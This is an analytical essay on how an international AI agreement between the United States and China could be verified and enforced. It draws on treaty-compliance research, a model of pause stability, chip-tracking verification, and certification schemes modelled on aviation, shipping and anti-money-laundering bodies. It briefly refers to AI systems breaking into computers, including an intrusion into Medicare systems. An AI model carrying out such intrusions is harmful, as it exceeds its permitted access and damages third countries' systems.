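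The treaty's history suggests that two rivals can write the first draft without losing much time to wider consultation, but that they should expect to offer other states something in return for their support. For AI, that might be access to advanced models or help with testing them. A smaller concession, and an easy one for the two governments, would be to agree that whenever one of their developers' systems breaks into a computer in a third country, they will tell that country as promptly as they tell each other.

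## What makes states comply with an agreement

If the United States and China promised to warn third countries about break-ins by their developers' AI systems, Australia would still need a reason to expect the warnings. A state that joins an agreement may later break it, and a state that complies may be doing only what it would have done anyway. An agreement makes countries safer only if it changes how states behave, which is harder to measure than the number of signatures or breaches.

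### Full compliance with an easy rule

If two states each plan ten very large training runs next year, a treaty that allows each of them twelve will have perfect compliance and prevent nothing. If a stricter treaty allows each state four runs and each carries out six, both have broken it, but together they have carried out eight fewer runs than they planned.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The paper compares states to school orchestras that play few wrong notes even after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals. A school board member may conclude that rehearsals don't matter, when the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

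Some Cold War arms control treaties required very little. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was not building any at the time, the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun, and both could add missiles on submarines. By Downs and colleagues' count, the second agreement would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

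They say much the same of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, citing research that found polluters had been ready to make the cuts voluntarily. This applies only to the original protocol, which aimed to halve the use of the main chemicals. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so any estimate of its depth is rough, as Downs and colleagues admit. It is still useful to ask how deep an AI agreement is. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced, for instance, would be hard for either government to break while "incident" remains undefined.

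### Mistakes or self-interest?

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) doubted that research could ever establish how well states comply in general. Downs and colleagues describe and criticise the pair's explanation of breaches. On this view, states seldom defy a treaty deliberately. They break it because its wording is unclear, because they lack the means to carry it out, or because social or economic conditions have changed beyond their control.

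If that is right, punishment is mostly a mistake. It is expensive, it works best against weak countries, and only major powers can impose sanctions alone. The punishing state may also need the violator's support later. Chayes and Chayes prefer settling disputes by consultation, giving states technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct visible to the others.

In parts of AI governance, states may fail to comply because they lack capacity or because the terms are unclear. If a treaty obliged every member to evaluate the models on its market, a government with only one AI specialist would probably fail to do so, and a fine would not fix the staff shortage. If a treaty required members to report serious incidents, they would also disagree in good faith about which incidents qualified.

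Downs and colleagues reply that compliance looks easy because states have mostly avoided deep commitments, and that deeper ones need more enforcement. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent survives if a cheater faces two rounds of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate for ever can support a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen. The figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but it is plausible that deeper commitments need more enforcement in any treaty that limits something states want to do.

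Their best historical evidence is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a deep agreement with serious compliance problems. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers each came to almost 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. Chayes and Chayes could attribute the American excess to unclear wording, since Washington argued that another clause allowed the extra weight. It is much harder to explain the Japanese and Italian cruisers that way, because each navy announced one size and built another. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

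The treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. Neither treaty set penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts look deep only when compared with a Soviet system that had since disappeared. This answer fits the 1991 treaty better than the 1987 one, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

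But states can also enforce an agreement themselves, without a court. Downs and colleagues count as enforcement any response that leaves a violator no better off than if it had complied, and either superpower could have answered a breach by building missiles again. Retaliation of this kind is the only enforcement the United States and China could realistically expect from each other on AI. Help and consultation may be enough to get most states to report incidents, but they give a government little reason to hold back a model it believes would put it ahead.

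### What 224 studies of treaties found

The dispute is partly about evidence, and *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious attempt to collect it. According to Hoffman's article for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, his team spent ten years searching 11 databases and reviewing 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties. It then pooled the results of the 82 better studies. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, it converted each into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly a result stands out from chance.

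*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties consistently succeeded in only one of six policy fields, trade and finance. It found no measurable overall effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, and a few may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

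For the five weaker fields, the team also compared four ways of holding states to account: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement showed any promise of making a treaty more effective. Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that enforcement here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific sanction. The team had planned the comparison in advance, listing policy field, enforcement and the number of parties among the things to examine in its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

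These results favour Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who rely heavily on transparency. The results are not decisive, however, because states choose whether to accept enforcement. If states accept it mainly when they already intend to comply, treaties with sanctions will look effective even if the sanctions make no difference.

The evidence that trade treaties succeed is also mixed. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, a later review by Campos, Larch and colleagues, collected 2,547 estimates of how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor affected trade. The estimates varied widely in size, sign and statistical significance.

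Studies found larger effects around the signing of a treaty than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change how governments behave. Governments may also have begun to change before they sign, in which case the treaty caused less of the change.

For frontier AI, the review's most important limitation is that it covered only treaties with more than two parties. This excluded the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with about five parties or fewer seemed to have more impact, but the review did not test whether this holds for two. None of the treaties governed AI. Statistical studies are also poor at detecting the prevention of rare disasters, so they might find no effect from a treaty that had prevented a war.

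Even so, this evidence offers little support for a large UN treaty on AI with annual reports and no penalties.

### When detection deters

Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking an agreement, but would lose 30 if detected, through sanctions, retaliation or the end of the agreement. If the probability of detection is p, the breach is worth 10 − 30p on average, which is negative only when p is greater than one in three. More generally, a state loses on average by cheating when the probability of detection exceeds the gain divided by the loss from detection.

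If detection also deprived the violator of its gain, a probability of detection above one in four would be enough to deter it. If the violator kept its gain and other states punished only half the breaches they found, the expected loss from detection would fall to 15, and the probability of detection would have to exceed two in three. If they punished fewer than a third, even certain detection would not deter it.

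Monitors also have to find the breach in time. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any given month, and that nobody can punish the violator once its lead is large enough. If the violator needs a year to build that lead, the monitors have a 72 per cent chance of finding the breach first. If it needs six months, they have a 47 per cent chance, and if it needs three months, only 27 per cent, which is no longer enough to deter. They would almost certainly find the breach within three years, but by then it would be too late to punish the violator.

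Time spent responding to a violation also reduces the time available to detect it. If the other side took three months to confirm a finding, agree on a response and restart its own programme, a six-month period would leave monitors only three months. In the Medicare case, OpenAI spent 30 days checking the facts before it told Australia, even though neither party had a strategic reason to dispute them.

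### How long could a pause last?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem as a pause between two AI powers, one six months ahead of the other. Both states stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At first, the follower progresses mostly through ideas that spread from the leader. These run out as it closes the gap, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

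The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the follower's growing stock of chips would let it close the gap faster. After two years, it could do so in less than six months.

Gan then adds invented payoffs. Each state gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that advances in secret gets 3.2 unless the other state finds out in time, in which case the other restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent. Each state gains 1.5 from the pause compared with racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

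| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Slowest average detection that still deters (months) | Cost of that monitoring to each state | Will both states pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

Monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a secret advance to succeed before the restart. If it cost twice as much, the states would never begin the pause. A two-month delay in responding would shorten the agreement to 10.9 months. If the follower also matched the leader's safety research under the agreement, the pause would be worth more to both, and the agreement would last 25.5 months.

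Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower still six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with such a follower could not start at the original monitoring cost, but could at half that cost. Proposals for long pauses face a harder test. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause frontier development for five years.

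In this model, monitoring can also deter a secret advance without being likely to stop one. At the lowest level of monitoring sufficient for deterrence, a secret advance would still succeed about two times in three. Reducing that to one in ten at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and lower each state's payoff by about 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth to it. A government that could not tolerate a single successful breach would therefore not sign.

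Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence of what real governments would accept, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that catching up is itself a decisive gain. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly advanced throughout the 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after the pause ended. If governments cared only about the final milestone, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

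A more serious difficulty is that a government's threat to restart is less credible the more it believes a race would be disastrous. Gan's main example uses milder risks than the underlying scenario, in which a race brings an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the scenario's risks, a leader that discovered a breach in the first six months would rather stay paused than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1, after more safety research had made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4.

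The window shrinks on the assumption that both states keep adding chips. If they limited computing power as well, the time needed to catch up would shrink more slowly or not at all. But the same chips serve paying customers, so limiting them would make the pause more expensive for everyone, including companies that train no frontier models.

### What states could check

Verification means giving one state more confidence that another is keeping an agreement, and it can be useful without proving compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey how the United States and China might do this. They assume that both governments strongly want an agreement, so the survey is better evidence of what is technically possible than of what either would accept.

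Large computing clusters are the easiest thing to check. With existing technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stayed there. Future chips might report their approximate location by timing signals to servers around the world, so states would not need to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for undeclared data centres, because few companies make advanced chips.

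Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need some idea of what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that customers' requests and small experiments used 6.9 million of these, only 300,000 remain. If a prohibited training run would need at least a million that month, the cluster can't have carried one out.

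Inspectors could confirm the entries by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. States could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Researchers have also proposed attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to confirm what the chip is doing without revealing the details. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they survey still need years of research.

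The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Negotiators would have to keep revising the limit as training methods improve. One proposal would have governments meet at least once a year to do so, while other researchers think every couple of months may be necessary.

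Inspectors could test the models' capabilities directly. Both sides would need to be sure that the tested model was the one in use, and that the tests revealed neither the model's weights nor the inspectors' methods. Secure hardware that runs only jointly approved software could help. But even the results of a technically perfect test would be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill probably lacks that skill, but one that passes may still be unable to do much harm outside the test.

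Employees could report things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether managers had ignored a warning. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, and other agreements have used them. However, employees would need legal protection. Without it, an American engineer who described a training method to an inspector from China might risk prosecution.

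None of these methods would necessarily have revealed the Medicare intrusion. To catch such incidents, monitors would need to track what models do while running, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult because it requires knowing about every copy. Their most promising suggestion is to secure the weights so that they cannot leave a data centre, and then monitor it closely.

### Who would inspect, and why states would resist

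In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) divide the work between an international body and its members. The body would set standards for the secure processors, oversee their manufacture and keep a register of chips and data centres. Its staff at a factory might include one person from each major bloc. National intelligence agencies would independently look for breaches and report what they found, as they do with nuclear weapons programmes.

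Scholefield and colleagues propose instead that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of powerful models, with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. But the existing network has no Chinese member, and China would be very unlikely to accept safety assurances from American and British institutes alone.

Rival states may distrust monitoring equipment as much as they distrust inspectors. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder what else an American-designed monitoring chip might do. The United States and China could design the chip together and justify every choice to each other. They could also each supply a processor for a device that works only when both processors produce the same output, which would cost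 more but require less trust.

States find it harder to agree on inspectors' access than on equipment. An inspector who can judge whether a training run is safe may also learn how to copy it, and an inspector's map of a military data centre could help a rival plan an attack on it. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also endanger the state that offers it.

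Gan's model leaves out the danger that a state loses secrets by opening its laboratories, because its monitoring cost covers only resources. At the start of the pause, each state's payoff is 0.64 higher than in a race. If the loss of secrets reduced either state's payoff by more than that, it would refuse the agreement.

Most of the verification methods that would reveal the least to inspectors do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace the missing technology, so states that want an agreement soon would have to let inspectors see more. A leading state with better AI techniques to keep secret has more to lose from this than a state that is behind.

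Counting chips reveals much less than inspecting a model, so it is probably the easiest form of access to negotiate first. A count in China would still show American officials which restricted chips had evaded US export controls, so China might want a promise that the United States would not use the information against the buyers.

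## Certifying states and making access conditional

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each government regulate its own AI developers, while an international body checks only that it does so properly. Other states would restrict trade with any government that failed the check. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification, because the body certifies a state's regulatory system and not individual firms or AI systems. Governments would have less to fear from inspectors because no foreigner would have to enter a developer's laboratory. The proposal is adapted from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where states already judge one another's regulators. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which the rules would cover.

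### How a state would earn its certificate

The plan assumes that the leading AI states have begun to regulate frontier AI at home. A group of them would found an International AI Organization, which would agree on minimum standards with national regulators and companies. Its auditors would check whether a state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the rules against money laundering, audits countries in a similar way. It reviews each country's laws and grades the country on 11 results that those laws should produce.

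Trager and colleagues sketch what the standards might contain. A government would have to license every model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train large models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would give their regulator details of a model before training it, and a data centre could not rent machines to an unlicensed developer. These duties would cover much of the pre-release work that the EU's AI Act exempts.

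Members would allow an AI product onto their markets only if every state in its supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states. A small state such as Kenya could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its territory, but its own courts would impose any penalties.

The organisation's staff would see little of the most sensitive material, because the host state's regulator would deal with the developers. Trager and colleagues hope this would keep secrets from leaking to rivals. But the auditors would depend on what the regulator told them. Suppose an American developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow models as capable as those that used to need 10²⁵, and the organisation could not correct the limit unless the American regulator disclosed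 the advance.

Few states could pass such an audit today. If the minimum standard required evaluation of frontier models, as EU law does, the United States would fail because its federal reviews are voluntary. Members would then have to stop buying American AI or lower the standard until the United States passed.

### Asking for trade restrictions or requiring them

In the basic version of the scheme, the organisation publishes its verdicts and each member decides whether to restrict trade with states that fail. In the strong version, a state must write those restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate.

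The difference matters because restricting trade also hurts the state that does it. Suppose that trading AI and its inputs with the whole world is worth 20 to a medium-sized state, that trading with part of the world is worth proportionately less, and that meeting the standards costs 4. If one country with 5 per cent of the market stays out, a member that cuts off trade with it gets 15 (95 per cent of 20, less 4), while a member that keeps trading and leaves the restrictions to others gets 16 (20 less 4). In the basic version, every member can reason this way. If they all do, the outsider keeps its full 20 without meeting any standard.

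In the strong version, a member that keeps trading with the outsider loses its certificate, leaving it only its trade with the outsider, which is worth 1. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, because governments would have to act together to avoid punishing a violator rather than to punish one.

The strong version is harder to launch because each member gives up trade with all non-members. If members hold a share m of the world market, a state gets 20m − 4 inside the scheme and 20(1 − m) outside it, so it does better inside only when m is above 60 per cent. For illustration, the table assumes that the United States has 45 per cent of the market, China 20 per cent and all other states 35 per cent.

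| Who stays out | Members' share of the market | A medium-sized state gets inside | It gets outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | 95% | 15 | 1 |
| China | 80% | 12 | 4 |
| The United States | 55% | 7 | 9 |
| Both | 35% | 3 | 13 |

With these shares, the members can exclude China but not the United States. If the United States left a scheme that everyone had joined, each medium-sized member would do better by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade, in which the departure of a few key markets turns the strong version of the scheme into the basic one or ends it. The example leaves out the safety that members gain from the standards, which would make them more willing to stay, and their dependence on American chip designs, which would make them less willing.

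The United States and China would probably help to run the organisation too, even though their regulators most need an independent judge. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, because those states might otherwise refuse to take part.

### Who disciplines an aviation regulator

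In late 1944, 52 governments accepted an American invitation and negotiated the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in just over a month. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could settle the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a global summit. Governments have held several summits in the three years since, but they have not created such an organisation.

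ICAO, a UN agency, began its safety audits of national aviation regulators in 1999. At the end of 2024, states had implemented an average of 67.71 per cent of what the auditors check, according to its progress report (ICAO 2025). Aviación al Día, a trade publication, gives 69.8 per cent for 2025. States scored lowest on resolving safety problems, at 57 per cent, and only 63 per cent on having enough qualified staff. AI regulators would probably do worse on staff, because they have to compete with developers for the same people.

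Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO postponed ten safety and 34 security audit activities at states' request. In the same period, its safety auditors identified eleven concerns of the most serious kind, and states resolved five. Nine such concerns were open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

National regulators, above all the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), impose the penalties. ICAO does not ground aircraft, and its spokesman described the red flags on its website as information for other countries, not a punishment, according to the trade magazine Airways. Category 1 is for countries that oversee their airlines in line with ICAO's standards, and Category 2 is for those that do not, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their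 existing US routes but not open new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, according to LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026).

Aviation therefore works much like the basic version of the AI scheme. Each country decides for itself whether to act on another's failings, and the American decision hurts because so many airlines want to fly to the United States.

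ICAO has also flagged Russia, one of the most powerful states. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia let its airlines register aircraft leased from foreign owners in Russia, although many were still registered in another country. HSToday put the number at close to 500. ICAO (2022) noted that under its founding treaty, no aircraft can be validly registered in two states at once. ICAO asked Russia for an explanation on 28 March and concluded on 26 May that there was an immediate safety risk. It later lowered Russia's airworthiness score to 77.4 per cent, according to The Insider's *ICAO red-flags Russia over flight safety*. The Russian outlet RBC reported that even China closed its airspace to the doubly registered aircraft. But Western states had already closed theirs because of the war, so the audit added little pressure, and Russia still had an unresolved safety concern more than two years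 later.

The United States faced no penalty from an audit when its own regulator failed. The FAA had approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. European regulators then insisted on reviewing Boeing's changes themselves. They could do so because they had engineers able to judge the aircraft and airlines that wanted to fly it. None of them had to declare the whole American system unfit. A European regulator might also find it much easier to refuse a particular American AI model than to decertify the United States.

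Trager and colleagues cite the safety record as evidence that the aviation regime works. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers by then. Better engines, radar and training must explain much of this improvement, and ICAO's audits could have contributed only to the last two decades of it.

### Shipping, banking and the ozone layer

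Shipowners can choose their regulator, because a ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, though they own few of the ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits flag states but cannot punish them. As in aviation, others impose the penalties, in this case the ports. European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships since 1982, and Canada later joined them. They now carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detain about 4 per cent of the ships. They rank flags by detention record, inspect ships flying the lowest-ranked flags more often and can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

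A detained ship earns nothing, so owners have a reason to avoid a flag with a bad record. Detention is a useful precedent for dealing with a state that tries to attract AI developers with lax rules, but it works less well when ships can avoid strict ports. Hundreds of old tankers carry Russian and Iranian oil under obscure or fraudulent flags to buyers who overlook this. Ports detain individual American and Chinese ships, but no major port has shut out either country's whole fleet over an IMO audit. The EU closed its ports to Russian ships in 2022, but it did so because of the war in Ukraine.

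Exclusion from finance can cost a country more. The G7 founded the FATF in 1989, and it now puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a grey list or a black list. It cannot fine them, but foreign banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier, and some stop serving them. A 2021 IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

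The FATF has disciplined some fairly powerful states. It blacklisted Russia, then a non-member, in 2000 and removed it in 2002 after Russia passed new laws. Also in 2000, it threatened to suspend Austria over anonymous savings accounts, which Austria then abolished. More recently, it grey-listed two of its own members, Turkey and South Africa.

The FATF has never listed the United States, even though it failed the American rules on identifying company owners in its 2016 evaluation. Congress passed a law to fix this, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The FATF would find it hard to punish this because a listing works through banks, and most large banks need access to dollars and therefore to the American financial system.

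The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for the strong version, because the treaty itself obliged its parties to restrict trade. They had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from states outside the protocol and later to stop exporting to them. They also had to ban certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Scott Barrett's coalition model predicts that only a few states will join a demanding agreement, and he argues that these measures help to explain why so many joined this one. Once most producers were inside, an outsider lost both suppliers and customers. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

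The parties also set up a fund, which began work in 1991 and has given developing countries more than $4 billion to switch to other chemicals. It is therefore hard to tell how much the trade measures achieved alone. The United States had pushed for the protocol, and American chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. American AI developers have nothing comparable to sell in place of frontier models.

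When large states broke the protocol, the other parties mostly treated them leniently. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop production on time. The parties recommended limits on its exports over its objections, but they also found foreign money to close its factories, which shut in 2000. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of one banned chemical and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The other parties imposed no trade penalty, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities closed illegal producers.

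The EU has come closer than any of these bodies to decertifying the United States. Under EU privacy law, the European Commission decides whether another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there freely. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of the American arrangements in 2015 and again in 2020. The Commission negotiated a replacement each time, and most data kept flowing under other legal arrangements, but the United States did make some concessions on surveillance. An AI scheme could likewise let independent judges review certificates, since judges have less to lose than ministers from a quarrel with Washington.

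### What would count as an AI import

Trager and colleagues would restrict goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, a category that could include almost any product. A Vietnamese shoemaker might plan its shifts with a model from an uncertified state. A German carmaker might buy a component whose software was written with help from an AI agent from such a state. A customs officer could not detect either use by inspecting the goods.

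Importers could demand records from every supplier, as buyers of certified timber do, but a supplier can easily leave a model out. Anyone can also download a model with published weights, alter it and rename it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with goods made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with solvents. In 1993 they decided that restricting these goods was not feasible, although they had banned refrigerators, which did contain the chemicals, without much difficulty. An AI scheme would likewise be easier to enforce if it covered only chips, models and paid access to models.

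A narrower scheme would also be easier to defend under trade law. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbid members to discriminate between trading partners, with exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security. The restrictions might have to pass a necessity test, which depends on how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive measure would work. A ban on shoes because of the factory's scheduling software would do badly on almost all of these criteria. Trager and colleagues think that controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass the test if they were effective.

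The WTO's judges have ruled on a scheme that certified states. An American law barred shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the judges accepted the aim but objected that the United States demanded essentially its own rules from everyone and had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporters. In 2001 they upheld a revised version that accepted foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness. An AI organisation's scheme should be fairly safe under WTO rules if it lets each state choose how to reach the standard, as Trager and colleagues intend.

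The security exception may not protect a certification scheme, because it covers only certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. But losing a case may matter less than it used to. A state that loses can block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when American objections to new judges left it without enough members. Members of a certification scheme would probably have more to fear from American tariffs than from a WTO ruling.

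### The exemption for military AI

The scheme would leave out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues exclude it for practical reasons, since arms control is slow and often fails, and companies do most of the leading work anyway. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues also expect civilian rules to make military AI safer, because armed forces buy much of their technology from the same companies.

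Aviation has a similar exemption, since ICAO's founding treaty does not cover military, customs or police aircraft. The exemption does little harm there because an airline can't easily avoid inspection by passing its aircraft off as military. A government could more easily move a training run into a defence programme, and the same model could then both write software for a ministry and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Governments would be most tempted to exempt the models that looked most valuable for security.

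The certifying body could limit this by exempting particular uses of a model rather than the model itself. If a developer sold any version of the model to civilians, its regulator would have to license the original training run. A model built only for the state would still be exempt, and a host state would probably insist on at least that exemption.

### Chips, a halt to superintelligence and shared benefits

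Other proposals reward good conduct with access to chips, frontier models or the benefits of AI rather than to markets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified regulation of frontier AI could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop such work until it is safe, possibly for decades. A gentler approach offers states a share in the benefits of AI, or access to frontier models, in return for joining an agreement.

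| Proposal | Who must join | What joining earns | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Permission to buy advanced chips in quantity | Receives no new advanced chips until it complies |
| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Assurance that rivals have stopped; security; use of AI infrastructure for permitted work | Faces sanctions, visa bans, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of its work on superintelligence |
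| Shared benefits or model access | The states and firms that own the models | Models, computing time or technical help | Loses access but keeps what it has learned |

Belfield's scheme avoids most of the supply-chain problem, because advanced AI chips are physical objects that few companies make. These chips account for fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A registry of them could begin with reports from six companies, all American except TSMC. The scheme would also give the current American chip controls a clearer purpose, since a country could regain access by regulating its developers. Belfield suggests that China could eventually regain access this way, although he expects the agency that sets the safeguards to begin without China.

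He admits that denying chips encourages smuggling and domestic production, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would resent a division between states that are allowed the chips and states that aren't. In 2024 he thought smuggling was fairly minor and a domestic Chinese supply chain was years or decades away. If China builds one sooner, the threat to withhold foreign chips will be much weaker.

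The penalty also works slowly, because a defector keeps the chips it already has. If each chip's performance doubles every two years, a defector would have 71 per cent of the computing power of a rival with the same number of new chips after a year without imports, and 25 per cent after four years. The penalty might deter a state that wants to stay at the frontier for a decade, but not one that expects to win a decisive lead in six months.

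None of the other four chip-making states could easily discipline the United States. Dutch chip-making machines contain American parts, and Taiwan depends on American military support. The agreement would therefore let the United States and its allies set conditions for everyone else while the American government continued to judge its own developers.

The superintelligence agreement would bind both leading states. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would start requiring licences, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, no one could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Many universities and medium-sized companies own that much, so governments would have to watch far more sites than under a threshold of 1,000 chips.

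Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that the United States would give up its lead. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore put pressure on states that stayed out, and could even disrupt their work. It would have less power over its founders, the United States and China. If either defected, the other could retaliate or resume its own programme, but no third state could force the defector back.

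Sharing benefits is the easiest offer for governments to accept. Trager and colleagues want the organisation they propose, or a sister body, to spread safe AI technology, and Belfield would give the agency he proposes a similar duty. This could persuade a country to join if it needs better medical or farming tools and has no developer to restrain. The United States and China have much less reason to join because they already have the models. The offer is also less useful to other countries when they can download models that trail the frontier by only a few months.

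States can also divert shared technology to uses other than those it was supplied for. The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, and states had begun supplying reactors to others before strong safeguards existed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI body could reduce this risk by keeping the model's weights and giving members access over the internet, so that it could cut off a member that misused the model.

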